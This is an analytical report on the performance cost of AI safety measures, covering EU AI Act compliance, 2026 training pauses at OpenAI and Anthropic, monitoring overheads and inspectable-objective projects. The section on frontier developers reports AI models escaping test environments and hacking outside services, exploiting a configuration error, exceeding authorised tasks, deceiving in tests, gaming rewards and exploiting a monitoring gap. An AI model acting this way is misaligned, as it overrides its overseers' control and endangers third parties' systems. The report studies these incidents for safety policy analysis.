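The transparency and oversight drafts matter more for architecture. The oversight draft was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A preference for readable designs seems unlikely, since a related international specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists models that people can read directly and methods for explaining opaque models afterwards as different technical approaches to the same problem.

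CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let some AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry is favourable. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry go into its next version, so anyone who wants a stricter rule, such as numerical limits, may have to wait for that version.

### A hiring tool built two ways

A hypothetical vendor sells hospitals a tool for shortlisting nurses. Annex III covers recruitment, and the vendor can't use the exemption for minor tasks because the tool scores individuals. The vendor is considering two designs, and all figures in this example are invented.

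The readable scorer awards up to 40 points for a work-sample test, 30 for experience, 20 for qualifications and 10 for languages. The vendor fitted the points to records of which past recruits stayed and did well. This probably makes the scorer an AI system under the Act, although the Commission's guidelines leave some doubt about simple regressions. The alternative is another company's language model, which the vendor fine-tunes on 50,000 applications and recruiters' decisions on them. It reads the whole application and scores it out of 100.

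| Duty | Readable scorer | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Review each criterion, such as whether experience points penalise career breaks | Search for unfair patterns by changing names or dates and rerunning |
| Data (Article 10) | Check a few fields for each past recruit | Check 50,000 applications written in free text |
| Technical file (Article 11) | State the points and how the vendor chose them | State the training objective, the data and the model it started from |
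| Transparency (Article 13) | Show the points for each criterion | Show the score and explain what past scores meant |
| Oversight (Article 14) | Let recruiters correct an entry or overrule the total | Let recruiters reread the application and overrule the score |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Declare accuracy and check for false entries | Declare accuracy and test for hidden instructions in applications |
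| Assessment (Article 43) | Carried out by the vendor | Carried out by the vendor |
| Explanation (Article 86) | List where the applicant lost points | Report which changed facts would have changed the score |

The hospital invites anyone who scores at least 60 to an interview. One nurse gets 24 points for the test, 12 for experience, 15 for qualifications and 5 for languages, for a total of 56. A recruiter notices that her experience score leaves out two years at a hospital abroad and corrects it to 18. Her total is now 62, so she gets an interview.

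The language model might also give her 56. If someone replaces the foreign hospital with a local one and the score rises to 63, the vendor has found the same problem, but only because someone thought to try it. The vendor could have the model write a reason for each score, but the model would be generating that text too, and it might not match what lowered the score. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after its engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A readable scorer with no such criterion couldn't make that exact mistake, though points for unbroken employment could also disadvantage women.

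The language model may still pick better nurses, because it can consider a paragraph about handling an emergency, which the form has no field for. The Act doesn't stop the vendor from choosing it for that reason. The vendor will need more information from the company that supplied the model, and Article 25 requires a written agreement between them that provides for this. A small vendor may struggle to get such terms from a very large supplier.

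Article 10 would be easier to meet with a third version, in which experts set the points by hand and a trained model only extracts the facts from each application. The vendor would still have to govern the extraction model's data, but would have no past hiring decisions to check for bias. For a system that involves no training, Article 10 applies only to its test data.

### What compliance costs

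In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system, which it assumed would cost about €170,000 to develop. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500. By these estimates, a readable design could save at most €14,500, and only if its compliance were free.

| Vendor's yearly margin on the tool | Penalty that €14,500 could offset for one year | Over five years |
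|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| €500,000 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| €2 million | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The saving matters most to small vendors, because the cost of a technical file doesn't grow with sales. A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS gave a higher estimate, about €29,000 a year for each system, which would let a vendor with a €100,000 margin bear a penalty of up to 29% every year. The same study estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up. Both designs need one, so this cost could drive a small vendor out of the market without affecting its choice between them.

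These estimates predate the Act's final text and rest on standard assumptions about working time, not on companies' accounts. They also don't compare readable and opaque systems. A readable design would realistically save some fraction of the total, perhaps mostly in data checks and documentation, where the hiring example showed the largest differences.

There is hardly any public evidence that companies have replaced opaque designs with readable ones because of the Act. It is too early to expect much, since the duties don't yet apply and most of the standards are unfinished. Companies can also respond without changing the architecture, by adding an explanation tool or not offering the product for a high-risk use.

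### Approval rules for cars

Carmakers face a stricter rule for entering the market than vendors of hiring software do, because they need approval from a national authority before they can sell a new type of car in the EU. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 EU regulation requires the manufacturer to analyse hazards, undergo an audit of its safety management, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report incidents after launch. It doesn't prescribe how the software chooses a path.

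UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains very specific rules for behaviour. When another car cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The rule applies if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds. An engineer could write this formula into a planner, but a network that has never contained it can pass the same test on a track.

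The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft relies on audits, tests, monitoring and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It, too, leaves the choice of architecture to the manufacturer.

A readable planner could still make approval easier, because road tests alone can't establish that a car is safe enough. The 2022 EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets it, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. Authorities must therefore also rely on simulation and on arguments about how the system works. A written objective strengthens the argument about the planner, but not the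 one about learned perception.

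## What frontier developers have given up for safety

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have mostly decided for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train or release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a new model. None of their models has an inspectable objective, so these decisions are examples of an alignment tax in general, but they show roughly how much two close competitors will give up for safety when no rule requires both to do so.

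### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI hadn't yet released, might be capable of serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

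Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back a larger run until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on 3 September and claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had the best results in software engineering, science and several other fields.

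The next pause began the same month. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tool found nothing useful, so it exploited a configuration error to send questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and stopping the run by hand took about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI abandoned the model that had reached the chatbot.

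During this pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". How much OpenAI gave up depends on how much more capable the new model was, which Jain did not quantify.

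OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, although Fable's result excludes nine tasks. If these figures are right, OpenAI still led on this test after shelving a model.

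The effect on revenue is harder to judge. OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale, so a pause could reduce revenue mainly by delaying the next product. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a figure for lost sales when it explained its summer pauses.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopping its own. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

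Anthropic had made other sacrifices before these incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of those it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features.

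The April freeze is better evidence than the summer pause that a developer will accept losses for safety, because Anthropic had no public scandal to respond to. But fixing broken training tasks also makes a model more useful, so some of the work probably gained Anthropic as much as it gave up.

The two companies' summer pauses also came close together. If both lose two weeks, neither falls behind the other. The companies don't seem to have coordinated the pauses. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed its own pause two weeks later.

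Strong releases soon after a pause are weak evidence of how much the developer lost by pausing. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around the time it disclosed its pause, had probably finished training well before then. Any loss from the pause would appear in later models.

### Converting delay into capability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The highest score on it has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a delay of $D$ days costs a developer about

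$$15 \times \frac{D}{365}$$

points if its progress stops completely while rivals continue at the usual pace.

| Delay or lag | Length | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | 14 days | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's larger training run | Less than 7 weeks | Less than 2 |
| From GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release to GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 to 7 weeks | 0.7 to 1.9 |
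| Anthropic's higher-risk training, if paused for 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.2 |
| Median time a model stays at the top | About 7 weeks | 2 |
| Typical lag of open-weight models | About 4 months | 5 |

A two-week pause is less than a third as long as a leading model typically stays in first place. A developer that pauses could lose first place for a while, but the delay is short compared with the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People still use those models, as the OpenRouter data showed, but at much lower prices. A company with OpenAI's research costs might not survive at those prices, so a four-month lag could be too long for OpenAI even though an open-weight developer can tolerate it.

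The figures for the pauses are probably too high, because research and smaller training runs continued. But delaying one very large run could set a developer back by more than the length of the delay if later models depend on that run. The index has no natural zero, so its points can't be converted into a percentage of performance. We therefore can't tell whether 2 points is more or less than the 2% to 11% by which hand-written driving planners usually trail the best learned ones.

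### Costs that continue after a pause

OpenAI took on two further costs that had no end date when it announced them. One is monitoring, in which detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for monitored inference (running models, as opposed to training them). If half of a developer's compute goes to monitored inference, its total compute bill rises by about 10%.

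By Leike's measure, 20% more computation at run time is a 20% performance tax, twice the level he thought might be prohibitive. But OpenAI's estimate covers training and evaluation, where customers don't compare prices. OpenAI also monitors Astra while customers use it, and warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Even so, it charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Efficiency gains can hide a safety cost of this size, although a rival with the same gains and no monitoring could charge even less.

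The other continuing sacrifice is live internet access during training, which OpenAI has replaced with stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards. The company says live access isn't necessary for training, so it presumably expects to lose little performance.

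A lasting cost can affect competition quite differently from a pause. If a developer needs a fraction $\tau$ more compute for the same result, and compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, it reaches each level of capability late by

$$\frac{\ln(1+\tau)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

With compute tripling every year (an assumption for illustration), a 20% overhead on everything means a lag of two months, or 2.5 index points. This overstates the lag if some progress comes from better methods, which need no extra compute. A design that improves more slowly than its rivals has a bigger problem:

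| Penalty | Points behind after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-week pause | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20% more compute for the same result | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Progress 10% slower | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

An inspectable design could have both kinds of lasting penalty. Searching through options at run time adds overhead, and an objective that leaves things out may limit how much the system gains from more data. The best learned driving planners have already overtaken PDM-Closed on the nuPlan benchmark.

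### The price of readable reasoning

Frontier models have no readable cost function, but many write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the closest thing they have to an inspectable part. It is much weaker than a readable objective, because engineers can't adjust it by changing a weight and the text may be misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

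Developers try not to train on a model's reasoning at all, which is part of what they give up to keep that reasoning readable. Rewarding reasoning that looks safe may teach the model to hide its intentions. Anthropic found this spring that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the reasoning, and preventing a repeat was one purpose of the April freeze. OpenAI tests how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both in training and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its safety requirements as a whole "slow the pace of model releases".

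Developers can also make reasoning easier to monitor by using more computation. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but used more computation overall. The size of this penalty depends on the task and the two models compared.

The money also doesn't buy complete monitoring coverage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

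### When safety and capability conflict inside a model

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a theory of how much capability a model must lose when its developers make it safer. The theory assumes that a model represents traits as directions in the space of its internal activations. A safety trait, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks, has a direction $u$ of length 1. The directions that matter for capability together form a subspace, and $P$ projects onto it. The alignment tax rate is then

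$$\lVert P u \rVert^2 = \cos^2 \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the safety direction and the capability subspace. At 90 degrees, developers can increase safety without affecting capability. At 60 degrees the tax rate is 25%, and at 30 degrees it is 75%.

The angle also determines how much safety a developer can gain without losing capability. A change that leaves capability untouched achieves $\sin \alpha$ of the greatest safety gain possible for a change of its size, which is 87% at 60 degrees and 50% at 30 degrees. Finding a software flaw to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit, so the angle for refusing to help with cyberattacks may well be small.

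In Young's theory, the tax has two parts. One depends on the structure of the data and never disappears. The other arises because the model packs many features into limited space, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's internal dimension. If the parts are 10% and 8% (invented figures), doubling the dimension lowers the total from 18% to 14%, but no increase in dimension brings it below 10%.

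The theory also covers conflicts between safety goals. If developers insist on preserving capability, the same equation applies, but the partial correlation between the two goals replaces the angle. This correlation excludes whatever the goals share with the capability directions, so two goals that conflict only through their overlap with capability no longer conflict.

These results depend on the assumption about directions, which may suit a trait like refusal better than a habit like staying within authorised limits during a long task. The theory also describes changes inside a trained network, whereas an inspectable objective is a separate part that scores the network's proposals, so the theory doesn't provide an estimate of that design's penalty. It is still a reason to doubt that larger models will eliminate every performance penalty from safety measures.

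### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place and others did not, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had warned in the earlier policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

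GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. A company that misses such a goal may be embarrassed, but it can keep training models.

The old pledge could have required a far greater sacrifice than anything Anthropic gave up later that year. A pause under it would have lasted until the safeguards were adequate, however far ahead rivals moved. Six months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic suspended some of its training for several weeks without having promised to. It was evidently willing to accept a limited delay, but not to commit in advance to an unlimited one. The race models predict something similar, because a leader can slow down for extra safety without falling behind only if the delay is no larger than its lead.

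OpenAI's monitoring and offline training come closer to a permanent sacrifice, but the company can drop either one without rebuilding its models. A developer that chose a less capable architecture because people could inspect it could not reverse that choice as easily, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made it. They may face a similar choice about whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. Researchers have built experimental models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. If such models became clearly better, a developer that kept its models' reasoning in words would fall behind for as long as it did so.

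## Whether regulated markets can shape general-purpose AI

Few of OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers insist on a readable objective. Buyers of aircraft systems, medical devices and self-driving cars have stronger reasons to want one, and a hopeful argument holds that they could eventually change how everyone builds AI. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. Buyers in regulated markets pay for readable designs despite the performance penalty.
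2. Their suppliers gain experience, which shrinks the penalty.
3. The tools and standards spread to other industries.
4. Developers of general-purpose models adopt them.

If each step had a 60% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the whole chain would have a 13% chance.

Regulated buyers probably won't pay for readability. The FDA, the aviation authorities and the EU AI Act mostly ask for evidence of how a product behaves or how its maker developed it, and a hospital buying a nodule detector cares how many nodules it finds. Experience has not always reduced the performance penalty of readable designs. The verified compiler CompCert removed about two-thirds of the speed penalty on Airbus's flight code, but hand-written driving planners, which led the nuPlan benchmark in 2023, now trail the best learned ones. Suppliers of opaque designs also gain experience, usually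 from more customers.

### Which methods have spread before

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. For a long time its main users were makers of products like computer chips, railway signals and flight software. Some software companies later adopted it, although no regulator required them to. In 2017 Mozilla put verified encryption code into its Firefox browser, and soon afterwards Google adopted verified code from an MIT project for the encryption library that Chrome uses. Amazon's cloud business now uses automated proofs to check whether a customer's access rules would let strangers read stored files.

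Encryption suited the method unusually well because an encryption routine has a short, exact specification that everyone shares, and one mistake can expose millions of connections. The verified routines also ran about as fast as the code they replaced, so Mozilla and Google gave up almost no performance by using them. This shows that a rigorous method can reach mass-market software, but because much of the work came from universities and corporate research laboratories, it doesn't show that regulated buyers can bring that about.

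Few developers outside avionics measure modified condition/decision coverage, the demanding test standard for the most critical flight software, because it takes a lot of work and most customers would never notice the difference. SQLite, the database software in practically every smartphone, is an exception, and its creator, Richard Hipp, has said he took the goal from the avionics standard. SQLite is a compact program whose small team expects to maintain it for decades, so the testing stays useful for much longer than it would for a frontier model that its developer soon replaces.

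California's vehicle emission rules are the best precedent for regulation changing a global product. California set the first US tailpipe standards in 1966, and federal law lets it set stricter standards than the national ones. Volvo introduced the three-way catalytic converter on its 1977-model cars for California. Within a few years the converter was common across the United States, and by the early 1990s new petrol cars in the European Union needed catalytic converters too.

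For years, carmakers built one version of their cars for California and another for the other 49 states. The technology in the Californian version spread largely because other governments copied California's rule.

A firm's choice between one version and two depends on a simple comparison. Suppose it earns revenue $R$, a share $s$ of which comes from customers who must have the readable design. If a performance penalty $d$ lowers what everyone else will pay by the same percentage, and keeping a second version costs $F$ a year, the firm sells the readable design to everyone only if

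$$d\,(1-s)\,R < F$$

Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in revenue, 5% of it from such customers, and the penalty is 2%. Selling only the readable design would cost it $950 million a year, which is 2% of its revenue from everyone else, so it would keep two versions unless the second cost more than that. A fine-tuned model or an added layer of checks costs far less, but a second architecture trained from scratch might not. The developer could also abandon the regulated customers, which would cost it $1.25 billion a year at a 50% profit margin. If the penalty were 3%, abandoning them would be cheaper than giving everyone the readable design.

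### The size of the regulated markets

No official statistics cover these markets, so the first three rows of this table are rough calculations based on fairly generous assumptions. The last row is the sum of annualised revenues from press reports in August 2026, which were over $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI.

| Market | Basis | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner software | About 1,400 Airbus and Boeing deliveries in 2025, at an assumed $5 million each | $7 billion |
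| Medical AI | 740 companies with FDA-authorised devices, at an assumed $10 million each | $7.4 billion |
| Driverless rides | Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week, at an assumed $20 each | $0.5 billion |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Press reports | Over $105 billion |

The regulated markets total about $15 billion, a seventh of what the two developers earn. Only a small part of that $15 billion pays for designs with readable objectives.

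A regulated market can influence a whole industry without being large. California buys only about a tenth of new American cars, but the companies that had to meet its rules also sold cars everywhere else. But most firms that write flight software or read chest scans don't build frontier models. When a hospital insists on a readable product, OpenAI loses a sale only if the hospital would otherwise have bought from it.

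### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is the largest current bet on AI that plans by searching for actions that score low on a cost function. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money. Investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. If suppliers in the three regulated markets spent a tenth of their revenue on readable designs, the total would be about $1.5 billion a year, only about 1.5 times what AMI raised in one round.

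AMI's target industries fit the hopeful argument well. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, lists healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation. Nabla, a health technology company co-founded by AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, has preferential access to what AMI develops. In its mission statement, reproduced by Conffab, AMI promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" for uses where reliability and controllability matter.

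AMI has not sold anything yet. LeBrun expected at least 12 months of fundamental research before any real-world application, according to IO+. In September, his co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and did not disclose product plans or a timetable (Okaz, *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*).

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about when a world model recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed. Under the theorem's conditions, the learned variables match the true ones up to a linear rotation. Engineers who worked out the rotation could then write guardrails about those variables, such as a cost term for the distance between a robot's arm and a person.

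The conditions are strict. The true variables must follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the training data must explore the possible states roughly evenly. The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. With evenly sampled data, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, meaning that its variables accounted for 95% of the variation in the angles. With data from a system trained to pursue a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. The typical error, as a fraction of the angles' normal spread, is

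$$\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

This is 22% in the good case and at least 71% in the bad one. If the angles normally vary by 40 degrees, the errors are about 9 degrees and at least about 28 degrees.

Regulated industries may well supply the wrong sort of data. Operators keep a chemical plant close to its set points, so its records rarely show what happens under other conditions, and nobody wants to explore a plant's possible states evenly. Current models of this type also proved brittle in a companion benchmark.

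In October, LeCun and Balestriero claimed that a small, well-trained model can represent the world better than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026)). If they are right, AMI's approach could be much cheaper to run on some tasks. But acting well in the world takes more than representing it well, and the claim doesn't show that anyone can write the objective. LeCun also said in April that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)).

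### Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came close to putting the hopeful argument into practice. In 2024, its Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA intended a successful demonstration to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify the AI's proposed actions.

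The programme has since given up part of that plan. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning into tools for modelling and proof, and Ammann has made cybersecurity the programme's initial focus. The programme ends in 2027.

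Her predecessor, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the funding changed. The agency had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI that could use its tools. But frontier models, whose developers the project hoped to influence, were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

Dalrymple still sees a way to reach those developers. AI companies need difficult tasks to train their models on, and a model can sometimes pass software tests without solving the problem. Passing a proof checker that way is much harder because the proof must cover every case. Developers might therefore adopt ARIA's tools to make their models better at programming, even with no regulated buyer involved.

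This would make the models' products easier to verify without making the models' objectives readable, but it could preserve some of what people want from an inspectable design. Ammann points out that when AI writes both the program and the proof, people need to focus on the specification, which states what the program must do. An engineer who can't read a model's goals could still read the specification for a power-grid controller the model wrote.

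Scale is the main technical obstacle. A US defence research programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Ammann notes that the effort needed to verify a system has historically scaled poorly with its size. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work.

### LawZero

LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is building a system called Scientist AI, which is supposed to predict what is true without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and block the action if the probability exceeds a threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

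The threshold is easy to read and edit. If an action is worth $b$ and the possible harm costs $h$, the guardrail should block it when the probability of harm $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{b}{h}$$

For an action worth $5 that might do $50,000 of damage, the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. A trained network estimates the probability of harm, so the design is a hybrid. Such small probabilities are hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that the actions the system allows cause harm less than once in 10,000 times, testers would need to observe about 30,000 of them without an accident.

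*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) summarises a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety that LawZero published in July. Training teaches the system to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give coordinated false answers over a long period, and nothing in its training pushes it to do so. LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety don't conflict. The argument depends on stated assumptions that LawZero hasn't yet tested, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that developers build around the predictor.

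LawZero started with $30 million, enough for about 18 months. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million more, according to LawZero (2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market pressure.

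Governments and investors are funding these three projects, whereas in the hopeful argument the money would come from regulated customers. Public money can keep a design in development despite a large performance penalty, but it doesn't make a commercial developer adopt the design.

### Agents, tools and objectives that nobody can write

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the best-known reason to expect such alternatives to lose. A tool AI gives people information or advice, while an agent acts on its own. Gwern argued that agents would win commercially because tool AIs have to wait for people. An agent that needs one minute for each of 20 steps finishes in 20 minutes. If a person takes five minutes to approve each step, the same job takes two hours.

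He also argued that agents would become more intelligent than AIs that passively answer questions. An agent should learn more because it can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem. One reply is that most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of data, so the agent could be a small addition to a large, passive predictor. Even if that is true, customers can prefer the version with the addition.

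Developers have behaved much as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because users want them. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how strong the incentive might be. In its scenario with autonomous agents, economies are nearly four times larger by 2045 than in the comparison scenario. Over 20 years, that gap would require about 7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The scenario assumes that someone solves AI's safety problems, so it indicates the incentive to build agents rather than the likely result.

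Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to LawZero's predictor than to AMI's planner, because LeCun wants to build agents, and a planner with a readable cost function can choose actions without a person approving each one. The planner's problem is that somebody has to write that function.

James Manyika, a senior executive at Google's parent company, objected in a published conversation with LeCun that searching for a good plan presupposes an objective function, but in science people often explore without knowing what they are looking for. LeCun answered that a system can estimate how reliable its own predictions are and try the actions whose results it is least sure about, much as babies drop toys to learn about gravity (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*).

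His answer works for curiosity but doesn't help much with ordinary office work. Say a company asks an AI to improve its customer service, and an engineer writes an objective that penalises complaints and cost. The plan that scores best may be to hide the complaints form. She can add a term to prevent that, but the system might then close difficult cases early or give refunds to anyone who sounds angry. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the problem to employment contracts, which can never cover everything that might happen. Courts, professional norms and common sense fill the gaps. A cost function lacks these unless a learned component supplies them, and people can't read that component.

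Inspectable objectives are harder to write for general-purpose AI than experience in regulated markets would suggest. Engineers could write objectives for insulin dosing and collision avoidance partly because those objectives have a few measurable terms. Experience with those terms would be of limited use to a company selling an assistant that drafts contracts and plans weddings.

### What the rules for frontier models reward

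Governments could also influence general-purpose developers directly. The EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Each provider must document its model, including what the model "is designed to optimise for". As with high-risk systems, stating the training objective probably satisfies this requirement. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can order a model off the market, so there is some risk of refusal. But these duties don't make an opaque model harder to approve if its test results are good.

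American rules address architecture even less. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits. The voluntary White House accord also provides for outside auditors. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and fixed the problems that turned up, and can do this equally well for readable and opaque models. Audits would help a readable design only if the auditors' standards included credit for inspecting the objective itself.

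OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases could matter more. A safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and test results alone may not be enough. As with self-driving cars, serious harm may be too rare to measure by testing, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use. Arguments about how the system chooses its actions are then valuable. LawZero makes this kind of argument, and a developer whose system has a readable objective could make a similar one.

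OpenAI could also build a safety case from monitoring, restricted internet access and the ability to shut a model down, all of which work with an opaque model. The proposal would therefore favour readable designs only if the regulator rejected some of these cases as too weak. In the robotaxi example, each percentage point of extra refusal risk for the opaque design added 0.85 points to the break-even penalty. A regulator that turned down one opaque model in 20 could add about four points, probably more than regulated customers would ever add by paying extra for readability.

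### Buying a frontier model and adding checks

Companies in regulated sectors are likely to buy a general-purpose model and put their own checks around it. Many makers of generative medical devices already build on another company's model, and driving companies have put similar checks around their own learned planners. LawZero also expects to serve this market, since it wants Scientist AI to guard other companies' frontier models.

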